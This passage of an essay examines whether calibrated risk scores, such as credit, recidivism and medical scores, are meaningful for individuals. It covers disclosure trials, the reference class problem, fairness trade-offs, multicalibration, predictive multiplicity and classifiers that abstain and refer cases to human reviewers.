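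The 10% rule also assumes that the person cares about the average result. Simeone considers cautious people too, who want the best result they can count on with a given probability. Someone who wants to be 90% sure of not losing her $500 should appeal only if the chance of success is at least 90%. Both kinds of people would benefit if decision-makers published how often appeals succeed at each score, because that would be an estimate of q itself.

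### Trials of giving people their own score

The largest trial here, reported in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019), studied 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student lender. In June 2015 the company began showing borrowers their FICO score, a widely used three-digit credit score, on its website. It emailed about 90% of them, chosen at random, to say the score was available, and sent the others nothing. The emails did not contain the score, so borrowers had to log in to see it.

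Over the first year, 21.4% of the borrowers who got emails looked at their score, compared with 12.3% of the control group. At the end of that year, 17.5% of the control group had a payment at least 30 days late. The email group's rate was 0.7 percentage points lower, and its average FICO score was 0.7 points higher.

Most people who got the emails never looked at their score, so these averages understate the effect on those who did. Assuming that the emails worked only by getting people to look, Homonoff and colleagues estimated that looking made those people 9.0 percentage points less likely to have a late payment, roughly halving the rate. Looking also raised their FICO scores by an estimated 8.2 points. For comparison, removing a bankruptcy from a credit record raises the score by 10 to 15 points.

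The effect on late payments was largest among borrowers who started with scores between 600 and 638, at 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4 for everyone else. It had faded by the end of the second year, although the gain in FICO scores lasted. Some borrowers stopped receiving emails after three quarters and did just as well a year later, which suggests that the emails did more than remind people to pay. In a survey that about 3,500 borrowers completed, those in the email group were less likely to overestimate their own score but had no better general financial knowledge, so learning their scores may be what helped them.

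This is good evidence that people can benefit from seeing their own score, but weaker evidence that a calibrated probability helps them decide what to do. A FICO score is not a probability, and the web page also showed each borrower two main reasons for the score. The researchers could not fully separate the effect of the score from the effect of the reasons. A smaller trial in Boston, which Bracha and Meier describe in *Nudging Credit Scores in the Field*, combined information about credit scores with text reminders. According to Homonoff and colleagues, only people with the lowest initial scores benefited, and out-of-date information about creditworthiness may have had unintended effects.

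Results in medicine have been weaker. Hollands, French and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, combined 18 trials in which people learned their genetic risk of conditions such as lung cancer, diabetes and heart disease. Some control groups got a risk estimate based on other information, and others got none. The main results were:

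| Behaviour | Trials | People | Effect (95% interval) | Value for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 6 | 2,663 | Odds ratio 0.92 (0.63 to 1.35) | 1 |
| Better diet | 7 | 1,784 | 0.12 standard deviations (0.00 to 0.24) | 0 |
| Physical activity | 6 | 1,704 | −0.03 standard deviations (−0.13 to 0.08) | 0 |

None of these effects was statistically significant, nor were the effects on drinking, medication use, sun protection or attendance at screening. The results did not make people more depressed or anxious. Most of the trials had a high or unclear risk of bias.

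Information about risk could change what individuals do without changing their average behaviour, because someone who learns that her risk is low might sensibly do less and cancel out somebody else's extra effort. But Hollands and colleagues also compared people who had a risky gene variant with people who didn't, and found no clear evidence that the two groups responded differently.

A better reply is that the trials were small. The emails about FICO scores reduced the odds of a late payment by only about 5%, and an effect of that size on smoking would fit well within the interval in the table, though the interval rules out a doubling of the odds of quitting. People may also find it easier to make a minimum payment on time than to quit smoking, and they can watch their credit score improve when they pay on time, whereas quitting smoking doesn't change their genes.

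Later evidence is mixed. *The effect of communicating the genetic risk of cardiometabolic disorders on motivation*, a meta-analysis that added trials to those of Hollands and colleagues, also found no improvement in diet or exercise. *Components, prospects and challenges of personalized prevention* describes newer trials in which advice based on people's genes increased their motivation, but finds little research on whether the increase lasts. *Consumer Health Informatics to Advance Precision Prevention* reports a trial in which 948 people took part. Learning one's genetic risk of melanoma did not reduce exposure to ultraviolet light over a year, but it did reduce sunburns by 28%, perhaps because people protected themselves better while outside.

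None of these trials tested whether knowing a calibrated probability helps people make better one-off decisions, such as whether to appeal. The closest study is *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2024). In its two online experiments, people made better decisions when they saw calibrated uncertainty along with an AI system's predictions than when they saw the predictions alone. But they were using AI advice, not receiving a decision about themselves. People in either position can misread a probability.

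### What the person knows and the model lacks

The proof compares only rules that use the forecast alone, and the person decided about nearly always has other information. Suppose 100 of the 300 applicants with a 20% risk know that their employer is about to cut jobs, and 45 of them would default. Of the other 200, 15 would. The score is still calibrated, because 60 of the 300 default. But an applicant who knows which group she is in has a risk of either 45% or 7.5%, and she would be wrong to act on 20%. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee does not apply to individual decisions, or to rules that use anything beyond the forecast.

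Defenders of the view can reply that the person should take the number as a starting point and adjust it. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) partly supports them, since it shows that combining several calibrated forecasts can sometimes do better than any rule that uses only one. But calibration alone does not determine how to combine them. Suppose the lender puts an applicant's risk at 20%, her own bank puts it at 8%, and both are calibrated for a population with a base rate of 16%. Her risk is 8% if the bank has all the lender's information and more, 20% if the lender has all the bank's information and more, and about 10% if the two forecasts rest on independent evidence. The lender's threshold of 15% falls within this range, so she would have to know what data each of them used to tell whether her risk is above it.

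Her private estimate may not be calibrated either. Homonoff and colleagues cite research in which more than 30% of people overestimated their credit scores. These people could benefit most from the number, but they may also be the most likely to dismiss it.

The objection therefore matters a good deal for a loan applicant but little for a patient with a suspected clot, who should mostly rely on a good score. An honest student already knows she wrote her essay, but she can still use the detector's number to work out how much evidence she needs to persuade the university.

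### The outcomes nobody sees

The other objection is that nobody may know whether the number is calibrated for the people who most need it. The lender can check its 4% score against the loans it makes, but it has no outcomes for the 500 applicants it refuses. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision selects which cases get a recorded outcome, or "label".

Suppose only 10% of the applicants with a score of 20% would default. Lending to all 300 of them would then earn €162,000 from the 270 who repay and lose €102,000 on the 30 who default, for a profit of €60,000. The lender would be turning away good customers and telling them they were twice as risky as they are, and nothing in its records would show this.

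More data of the same kind does not help. Even millions of applicants who scored 4% and repaid their loans would not be a random sample of applicants who scored 20%. Höltgen calculates that if a system's predictions are off by 20 percentage points on average, no more than 0.4% of random samples of 500 cases would show an error below 5 points. But the calculation applies only to unbiased samples.

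Exceptions to the rule can also mislead. A loan officer might approve 30 of the 300 because she knows they have savings that the system did not count. If only two of those 30 (7%) defaulted, that would not show that 20% was too high for the other 270, whom she had reasons not to approve.

Medicine has a similar problem. When patients with a 30% risk take a drug that prevents the illness, hardly any of them fall ill, and nobody can observe how many would have fallen ill without it. Zhao and colleagues add that hospitals often can't follow up all their patients. Researchers can still check a diagnostic score by giving everyone in a study the definitive test, whatever their score.

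A lender could do something similar by approving a random selection of the applicants it would normally refuse. If the 20% is right, each of these loans loses €200 on average, since 0.8 × 600 − 0.2 × 3,400 = −200. A test with 100 loans would cost about €20,000, but the measured default rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 28%, which includes the 15% threshold. With 400 loans, the range would narrow to about 16% to 24%, but the test would cost about €80,000. About 80 of the 400 borrowers would default, so the test would harm them as well as the lender.

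## The view that the number describes a group, not the person

Suppose the lender runs this experiment and finds that exactly 20% of the applicants with a score of 20% default. An applicant with that score could still object that the figure describes 300 people, that she is only one of them, and that she also belongs to other groups with different default rates.

She is one of 100 homeowners among the 300 applicants with her score, and 12 of those homeowners would default. She is also one of 100 who are self-employed, and 30 of those would default. So her risk is 20% if the lender goes by her score alone, 12% if it also counts her home, and 30% if it counts her work instead. All three rates are correct, but with a threshold of 15%, she gets the loan only if the lender counts her home and ignores her work.

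A reference class is a group in which the frequency of an outcome is used as the probability for one member. The difficulty of choosing that group is called the reference class problem. Hu traces the problem to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn and to Hans Reichenbach, who named it.

The narrowest group, here self-employed homeowners, may be too small to give a precise rate. Suppose there are 20 of them among the 300. Given the rates above, anywhere from none to 12 of the 20 could default, so her risk could be anything from 0% to 60%. If the lender found that four of them defaulted, the rate would again be 20%, but with so few cases the 95% interval would run from about 6% to 44%. Adding more facts about her would narrow the group further, but twenty yes-or-no facts define over a million groups, most of which would contain no past applicants. A description that fits only her gives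 a rate of either 0% or 100%.

In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that every major interpretation of probability faces this problem, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He suggested treating probabilities as always relative to a description. We can ask how likely John Smith is to reach 61 given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, but not how likely he is to reach 61 without any description. On this view, the applicant has a 12% risk given her home and a 30% risk given her work, but no risk independent of a description. This is coherent, but the lender still has to make one decision about her.

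### From the group to the individual and back

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) looks for a way to assign a risk to an individual. One of his examples is the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure apparently came from a genetic testing company's website, which gave "up to 87%" as the risk for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Dawid asks whether she was right to treat it as her own risk.

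He first tries to derive individual risks from group frequencies. If a coin has landed heads in 30% of a very long series of tosses under identical conditions, it is reasonable to put the chance of heads on the next toss at 30%. People are never identical, but the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a weaker condition, exchangeability, is enough. Members of a group are exchangeable if you have no reason to tell them apart, so that you would consider any pattern of outcomes just as likely if they swapped places. If you learned the group's long-run rate, it would then be the right probability for each member. But this works only while you know nothing that distinguishes them, and the lender knows that the applicant owns her home.

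Dawid uses the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam, to show how quickly the choices multiply. Suppose Karl fails 10% of his exams in other subjects, and 40% of other students fail statistics. Either figure could count as his risk of failing, and combining them properly takes advanced mathematics. If Karl could retake the statistics exam indefinitely, his failure rate over those attempts might seem to be the right figure.

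Karl's long-run failure rate is a poor measure of his risk on the first attempt if each failure makes him less confident and so more likely to fail again. Dawid compares this to drawing balls from an urn that starts with one red ball and one green ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The chance of red on the first draw is one half, but the long-run share of reds could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. Karl's long-run failure rate would likewise depend on his luck in the early attempts. Dawid notes that criminal careers may be similar, because one offence can make another more likely.

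Dawid sees little evidence that a person has a "deep" risk, a stable value that their risk would settle at as we took more facts into account. The group of matching people shrinks until only one person is left, and with enough physical detail even the result of a coin toss might become certain.

He then tries the opposite direction, starting with a forecast for each individual and testing the forecasts against group frequencies. A weather forecaster announces a chance of rain every evening, and her forecasts have to pass stricter and stricter tests:

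- Her average forecast matches the share of days on which it rains.
- Her forecasts are calibrated at every number she announces.
- Her average forecast is also right on days that somebody picked without looking at the weather, such as every second day.
- It is right even on days picked by using anything she knew when she made the forecast, such as Tuesdays after two days of rain.

Dawid proved in 1982 that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass the strictest test, the difference between their forecasts shrinks towards zero over time. That is close to what the applicant wants, because the forecasters are no longer free to choose their numbers.

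The result still doesn't determine the applicant's individual probability. The forecasts have to agree only in the long run, so a forecaster could change any finite number of them, including hers, and still pass the test. No computable method can guarantee a pass for every possible sequence of weather. The result also depends on the information used. If the lender's information puts each person in a group at 20% risk, better-informed forecasts would average 20% across the group but could vary widely from person to person, and they would be just as valid.

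Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist. He would still be willing to forecast, for example, whether a prisoner will commit a violent act if released on parole, and would ask others to judge the forecast by his record as a forecaster. He suggests that the law could specify which facts such forecasts should use. This would make the forecasts easier to test but leave out other relevant facts. A person with a good case might appeal on that ground. Even if the applicant never learns her "real" risk, the lender can tell her which facts went into the number.

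### Whether a calibrated score means the same for everyone

Much of the debate about fair algorithms assumes that we can establish what a score means by calibrating it within groups, such as men and women. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that a score calibrated in this way is equally good evidence whichever group a person belongs to. If a score is not calibrated within groups, the same score corresponds to different probabilities in different groups, and a decision-maker who takes it at face value seems to treat people differently because of their group. The philosopher Robert Long also connects calibration with how strongly a decision-maker should believe that a person has the predicted outcome.

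Hu calls this the "Same Meaning picture", and objects that everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, everyone has a score of 8, which stands for a probability of 80%. There are eight groups of equal size, and the outcome occurs at these rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

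The average in every row is 80%, so the score is calibrated by race, by age, and by the two combined. It is not calibrated by sex, because the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is white, female and 20 years old. Her score means 80% if we treat her as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we treat her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. The score's calibration by race does not help us choose among these figures.

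Hu also argues that only a perfect system could be calibrated in every group. Of the lender's 300 applicants with a score of 20%, 60 would default. Those 60 are also a group, with a default rate of 100%, and the other 240 are a group with a rate of 0%. To be calibrated in both groups, the system would have to give every defaulter a score of 100% and everyone else 0%.

Hedden could reply that nobody can identify those 60 people in advance, so no decision-maker could be expected to take the group into account. That seems right, but it does not help with Emily, whose sex is easy to find out. Hu adds that anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up its rate and would not need calibration to reassure them. Without knowing the right group, they could not be sure that calibration by race or age had settled what a score means.

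Defenders of calibration could fall back on the weaker claim that scores mean the same on average for women as for men. Hu calls that "cold comfort" to someone who has a single score. She allows that calibration could still help diagnose other kinds of unfairness. Her example suggests that Emily can use the 67.5% to show that the system overstates women's risk in general, and ask for a correction, even though she can't learn her own true risk from it.

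### Why calibrated scores can have unequal error rates

An applicant who would repay may care less about what her score means than about her chance of a wrongful refusal. That chance can differ between groups even if the scores are calibrated in both. Suppose a system gives only two scores, 10% and 40%, and the lender refuses everyone with a score of 40%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a score of 10% | 800 | 400 |
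| Applicants with a score of 40% | 200 | 600 |
| Would default | 160 | 280 |
| Would repay | 840 | 720 |
| Would repay but get a refusal | 120 (14% of those who would repay) | 360 (50%) |
| Would default but get a loan | 80 (50% of those who would default) | 40 (14%) |

A score of 40% means the same in both groups, but someone who would repay is three and a half times as likely to get a refusal in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a formula in 2017 that explains why:

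f = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × d.

Here f is the share of good borrowers whom the lender refuses, b is the base rate, v is the share of refusals that go to people who would default, and d is the share of defaulters whom the lender refuses. In the example, v is 40% in both groups. If two groups have the same v but different b, f and d can't both be the same across the groups. The lender could use different thresholds to equalize the error rates, but a refusal would then imply a different risk in each group.

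Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result about the scores themselves. Suppose the scores are calibrated in both groups, and the two groups have the same average score among people who would default and the same average score among people who would repay. Then either the predictions are perfect or the two groups default at the same rate.

A person could not learn her own risk of a mistake from equal error rates either. The 50% is a frequency among good borrowers in group B, and each of those borrowers also belongs to other groups with other error rates. Hu makes this point about statistical tests of fairness in general.

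The best-known dispute of this kind is about COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. The developer replied that the scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims can be true because the two groups had different measured reoffending rates.

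The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS in the same year, in *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis argued that using his score violated his right to an individualised sentence. The court upheld the sentence but required a written warning in any presentence report that contains such scores. The warning must state that the scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. It must also cover the secrecy of the scoring method and doubts about its treatment of minorities. Judges may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

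The warning about group data is true of every risk score, good or bad, so it doesn't help a judge decide how much weight to give this one. It is also true of the judge's own experience, which comes from other defendants. A warning would help the defendant more if it named the group, gave its reoffending rate and listed the important facts about him that the tool had ignored.

### Calibrating in many groups at once

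If calibration by race and age is not enough for Emily, developers can add more groups. In 2018 Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of a long list of groups that may overlap. Among people in the same group with the same score, the share who have the outcome must match the score to within a small tolerance.

The algorithm starts with any predictor and repairs it one group at a time. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) explains the basic step. The algorithm finds a group that is large enough to measure and whose actual rate differs from its average prediction by Δ, then adds Δ to the prediction for everyone in it. If the group makes up a share μ of the population, the mean squared error falls by exactly μΔ². The error can't fall below zero, so the algorithm can make only a limited number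 of repairs of any given size.

In Hu's example, everyone starts with a prediction of 80%. Women have an actual rate of 67.5%, so the algorithm takes 12.5 percentage points off their predictions, and the error falls by 0.5 × 0.125², or about 0.008. The algorithm adds 12.5 points to men's predictions. The actual rates for white and Black women are 65% and 70%, so white women lose another 2.5 points and Black women gain 2.5. The 20-year-old women now have an average prediction of 67.5% and an actual rate of 65%, so they lose 2.5 points too, which leaves Emily at 62.5%.

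After similar repairs for everyone else, the average prediction is right in every group defined by one or two of the three traits. But Emily's score is now 62.5%, which is further from 70%, the rate for 20-year-old white women, than it was after the first repair. This is why multicalibration checks each score within each group as well as the group's average. Only 20-year-old white women have a score of 62.5%, so the algorithm finds the mistake and raises their score to 70%.

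This is an improvement for Emily, who started at 80%. But if she has a disability and the list of groups doesn't include disability, nothing guarantees that 70% is right for people like her. Adding disability helps only if the group has enough people to measure. Hu accepts that multicalibration can make predictions more accurate, but says it makes progress on what scores mean only to the extent that it comes closer to solving the reference class problem. Two multicalibrated models can also disagree about Emily, because many sets of predictions can pass the same tests.

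*Personalized Prediction By Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* (2025) instead starts with the person and looks for the group containing her in which a simple rule makes the most accurate predictions. The paper cites a 2020 result by Juba and Li that no efficient method exists for learning such groups when they can combine conditions with "and", such as self-employed and a homeowner and over 40. Even if the search succeeds, the predictions are accurate only on average across the group, and the person could still be an exception.

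### When equally accurate models disagree

A lender could also have built a different model that was just as accurate overall but gave the applicant a different answer. This is called predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for it, because applicants may have reason to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have accepted them.

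The choice between models of similar accuracy can change the prediction for a lot of people. In 2020, Marx, Calmon and Ustun examined all the linear models that were within about 1% of the best one's accuracy on a set of COMPAS data. For 44% of defendants, at least one of these models gave a different prediction from the best one.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement in data from Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. They built 78 simple scoring models of similar accuracy from the records of earlier releases and tested them on 1,881 releases in 2019. The models predicted who would return to prison under a new sentence within five years. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and all 78 gave the same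 prediction for nearly 70% of people.

The models agreed much more often than they might have, because they tended to make the same mistakes. They did so even though they weighted the facts about a person quite differently. Most of their disagreements were about people close to the threshold. Comparable models were wrong about 35% of people in this test, and if 78 such models had spread their mistakes as evenly as possible across everyone in the test, two of them would have agreed only about 54% of the time.

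The average combines two groups of people. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of people, so the choice among them made no difference to that group. For the other 30% or so, two randomly chosen models disagreed about 30% of the time. The choice of model could affect a larger share of people, because the 78 were only a sample of the possible models and another might disagree about someone on whom they all agreed.

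A prediction can also be wrong when the models agree. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns, so that a person counts as a likely reoffender only if all the models agree. Their error rates imply that about half of the people all the models flagged did not return to prison. The policy still lowered the false-positive rate to 28%, compared with an average of 43% for similar models used singly, but it raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%.

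A person might want to know how much the models disagree about her in particular. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measure this with a "conflict ratio", the share of comparable models that are in the minority. If 30 of 100 models would refuse an applicant and 70 would accept her, the ratio is 0.3. The maximum is 0.5, when the models are evenly split.

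The ratio depends on how developers build the alternative models. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half the cases were toss-ups. When they trained 10,000 models on the same sample, the models often agreed about these cases, which hid much of the conflict. Training just 200 models on resampled versions of the data revealed far more of it. The ratio also depends on which models count as comparable. In an experiment with American survey data, the best model was right about 78% of people, and the researchers accepted any model within 10 percentage points of it, though few lenders would consider a model with 68% accuracy equally good.

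Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the ratio could help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which will require them to document a high-risk system's accuracy for "specific persons". But the phrase continues "or groups of persons", so a developer could argue that group figures are enough. The proposal would also give the ratio to the organisation using the system, which might not pass it on to the applicant.

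### How Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein make two models agree

Roth and colleagues argue that two equally accurate models that disagree a lot can't both be the best available, because their disagreement shows where to improve at least one of them.

Suppose the lender and a rival bank have different models, along with fresh data on 10,000 people whose repayment outcomes are known. The procedure works like this:

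1. Find everyone on whom the models differ by more than a chosen margin, say 10 percentage points. Suppose there are 2,000 such people.
2. Split them into those for whom the lender's prediction is higher and those for whom the bank's is higher. Suppose the lender's is higher for 1,200, with an average of 24% compared with the bank's 12%.
3. Check how many of the 1,200 defaulted. If 14% did, the lender's average was off by 10 points and the bank's by 2.
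4. Do the same for the other 800 people, and choose the model and group with the largest error, taking the size of the group into account. Suppose this is the lender's model on the 1,200. Subtract 10 points from its prediction for each of them.
5. Start again with the corrected model, and stop when the models differ by more than the margin for only a small share of people.

The fourth step reduces the lender's mean squared error by 0.12 × 0.1², or 0.0012. An applicant whose risk the lender had estimated at 22% now has an estimate of 12% and gets the loan. The process has to end because every round makes one of the models more accurate by at least a minimum amount. According to Roth and colleagues, predictive multiplicity arises when developers insist on a particular type of model. A corrected model may no longer be of that type. SCHUFA's score, for instance, might no longer be a simple sum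 of points from twelve criteria.

The guarantee can require a lot of data. Suppose we want the models to differ by more than ε for at most a share α of people. Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, 1/(α³ε²) cases are sure to be enough. That is 100,000 cases if α and ε are both 10%, and ten billion, more than the number of people alive, if both are 1%. Roth and colleagues call the amount "remarkably small", mainly because it does not grow with the complexity of the models, and in practice far fewer cases might be enough. But they illustrate their result with two models that agree to within one percentage point on 99% of people, and few institutions could rely on the guarantee at that level. A lender would also need outcomes for people it had refused, which it normally lacks.

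Roth and colleagues stress that agreement between two models does not make their predictions true. If both models gave every applicant the base rate of 16%, they would agree perfectly and the procedure would stop immediately. Data on outcomes alone also cannot show whether every day has a 50% chance of rain or God decided in advance, at random, which half of the days would be wet.

They also consider Kasey, one of the 1% on whom the models still disagree. They can make no claim about his true probability. But because so few people are like him, an institution can have experts examine each case or use whichever prediction is better for him. Singh and Castillo's policy follows the same idea, but in Catalonia it would apply to about 30% of people instead of 1%.

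Roth and colleagues also describe a "contestable" model that anyone can challenge by naming a group for which its average prediction is wrong. If the data confirm the error, the model changes. But a challenge fails if the group is too small to measure. Emily could use a challenge to have women's scores lowered, but not to show that the system was wrong about her alone.

### Whether the reference class problem is a problem at all

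Höltgen argues that there is no true probability for a prediction method to get right or wrong. On his account, every probability is the output of such a method, which reduces a situation to a limited set of facts and then turns those facts into a number. Even the one-in-six chance of a fair die depends on ignoring details of the throw. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used some of these details in roulette to predict results better than chance. Different methods give different numbers, and Höltgen says we should pick one that we can expect to be calibrated on the sets of events we care about.

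Höltgen answers Dawid's question that Angelina Jolie was right to treat the 87% as her own risk, provided she understood that it depended on a model. This makes sense of how people use such numbers. Jolie had to decide about surgery, and the doctors' method, which used her gene mutation, was the best she had. She could use the 87% without believing it was a physical fact about her body.

The account works well for the lender, which cares about how many of its borrowers default. If the lender divides the 300 applicants with a score of 20% by home ownership, it predicts a 12% risk for homeowners and 24% for the rest. If it divides them by employment, it predicts 30% for the self-employed and 15% for the others. Both methods correctly predict 60 defaults. The lender can choose between them by accuracy. Employment has a slightly lower mean squared error (0.155, compared with 0.157 for home ownership),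 which puts the applicant's risk at 30%.

But that comparison covers all 300 applicants. Among the 20 self-employed homeowners, the default rate could still be 0% or 60%, so the method that is more accurate overall could be much less accurate for her. She cares only about her own loan, and a prediction about a single loan is calibrated only if it is 0% or 100% and turns out to be right.

Höltgen suggests that we judge policies instead of single decisions, but accepts that for a few grave choices, such as a treatment for breast cancer, we can't expect the predictions to be calibrated on so small a set. He argues that a good record still gives some reason, though perhaps a small one, to trust the next prediction, and that people may sensibly be more cautious when the stakes are high. A patient can follow that advice, but a loan applicant has no say in the prediction method or the threshold.

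## The view that protection lies in the system declining to decide

A loan applicant who has no say in the threshold would have less to fear from it if the lender's system decided only the clear cases and sent the rest to a loan officer or a further test. She would not need to know what 20% means or which group it describes, because nobody would refuse her based on a doubtful number. This arrangement is called selective prediction, and a system abstains when it leaves a case undecided.

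The idea should appeal to people who can't interpret a confidence score or never see one. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) describe the ability to decline as a basic safeguard, since no system can be reliable on every case. The system may not even need a precise probability. As Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, a system that decides every case above 80% confidence only has to determine which side of 80% a case is on, not whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

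### Chow's rule

In 1970 Chi-Keung Chow worked out when a system should abstain. In the version that Charoenphakdee and colleagues give, a correct decision costs nothing, a mistake costs 1 and a referral costs c. If the system's preferred answer has a probability p of being right, deciding costs 1 − p on average and referring costs c. The system should therefore refer the case when c ≤ 1 − p, or in other words when

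p ≤ 1 − c.

If a referral is 0.1 times as bad as a wrong answer, the system should refer cases where its confidence is below 0.9. If a referral is 0.3 times as bad, it should refer only those below 0.7. If a referral is more than half as bad, a system that chooses between two answers should never refer a case, because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 0.5.

In an example of 1,000 cases, the system is 95% confident about 600, 75% confident about 240 and 60% confident about 160, and these figures are calibrated.

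| Cases the system decides | Mistakes | Error rate | Total cost if a referral costs 0.1 | Total cost if a referral costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 154 | 15.4% | 154 | 154 |
| The 840 with 75% or 95% | 90 | 10.7% | 106 | 138 |
| The 600 with 95% | 30 | 5% | 70 | 150 |

The best choice is to refer 400 people if referrals are cheap and 160 if they are expensive. The other 240 people therefore get an automatic decision when referrals are expensive, although each has a 25% chance of being wrongly judged.

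The decision-maker weighs mistakes against referrals by their consequences for itself. For one of those 240 people, a mistake might mean losing a home and a referral might mean waiting a week. If she thinks the mistake is 50 times as bad as the wait, she would want a referral whenever the system's confidence is below 98%.

The same conflict appears in the lender's costs in euros. At a 20% risk of default, lending costs the lender an average of 0.2 × 3,400 = €680 compared with a perfect decision, and refusing costs it 0.8 × 600 = €480. If a referral costs €500, counting staff time and the reviewer's mistakes, the lender will automatically refuse all 300 of these applicants, including the good ones. If the lender also counted €1,500 of harm to each good applicant it refused, refusing would cost an average of 0.8 × 2,100 = €1,680, and referring all 300 would become the cheapest option.

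Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that in practice nobody knows them exactly, and the costs are usually unknown too. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs badly when the probability estimates are far off. A system that reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time will refer too few people, and those it should have referred will have no sign that their cases were doubtful.

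### What the system still gets wrong

Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself. In the table, cutting coverage from 100% to 60% reduces the error rate from 15.4% to 5%. A decision-maker can set a maximum error rate and let the system decide as many cases as that allows, or fix the coverage and accept the resulting error rate. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods. A bank with enough staff to review 16% of its applications would probably fix the coverage at 84%. Whether an applicant gets a review would then depend partly on how uncertain the system is about other applicants.

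The system was confident when it made the remaining 30 mistakes, so abstention does not help the people they affected. A person who is certain that a system is wrong about her may well be one of them. Robert Dillon's "93% match" and Orion Newby's 100% would both have passed an ordinary confidence threshold. Turnitin's practice of hiding its lowest scores would not have helped Newby.

A fixed penalty for referral also takes no account of how good the reviewer is. In "learning to defer", which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, the penalty depends on what the human expert would decide, so the system can allow for the expert's weaknesses. A system that is right about 75% of a certain kind of case should keep those cases if the reviewer gets only 60% of them right, but it should refer cases where it is 90% confident if the reviewer gets 98% of them right. This seems better for the person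 than a rule based on confidence alone, but developers need to know how often reviewers are wrong, and lenders can't observe whether the people their reviewers refused would have repaid. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, add that the method does not let the decision-maker control how many cases are referred, which could make the method very expensive.

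Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, lets a system give a set of answers instead of one. The developer measures how badly the true answer fitted the model's prediction in past cases with known outcomes. For a 90% guarantee, the developer chooses a limit on misfit that about 90% of those cases fall within. The set for a new case contains every answer within that limit. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, its set has at least a 90% chance of containing the true answer. For a loan, the set could be "will repay", "will default" or both, and a lender could refer everyone whose set contains both.

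The 90% guarantee is an average over all applicants. It holds even if the sets are right for 95% of 900 ordinary applicants and only 45% of 100 unusual ones, because 855 + 45 = 900. It can also overstate the accuracy of the system's automatic decisions. A set that contains both answers can't be wrong, so all the mistakes fall on people who get a single answer. If 600 of 1,000 applicants get both answers and the sets are right for exactly 900, the 100 mistakes all fall among the other 400, and a quarter of the automatic decisions are wrong.

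### Who gets referred

Abstention can widen the differences in accuracy between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using photographs of celebrities, pictures of birds, online comments, chest X-rays and pairs of sentences. They chose data on which earlier work had found models relying on misleading clues. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model can therefore learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients most need the diagnosis, since they may not have been treated.

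Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the systems abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little. When the system answered for only half of the sentence pairs, that group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. For the celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell. On the other three datasets, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

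Abstaining when unsure can lower a system's accuracy if the system is wrong more often when it is confident than when it is unsure. For example, a system might be confident about 50 of 100 people and wrong about 30 of those 50, and unsure about the other 50 and wrong about 15 of them. It would be right about 55% of the whole group. If it abstained whenever it was unsure, it would be right about only 20 of the 50 people it still decided about, or 40%.

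Jones and colleagues partly remedied this by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved the results for all the groups. But this method requires developers to know which group each example belongs to during training. The researchers also chose their data for this weakness, so the study shows that the problem can happen but not how often it does. Only the X-ray data involved anything like a decision about a person.

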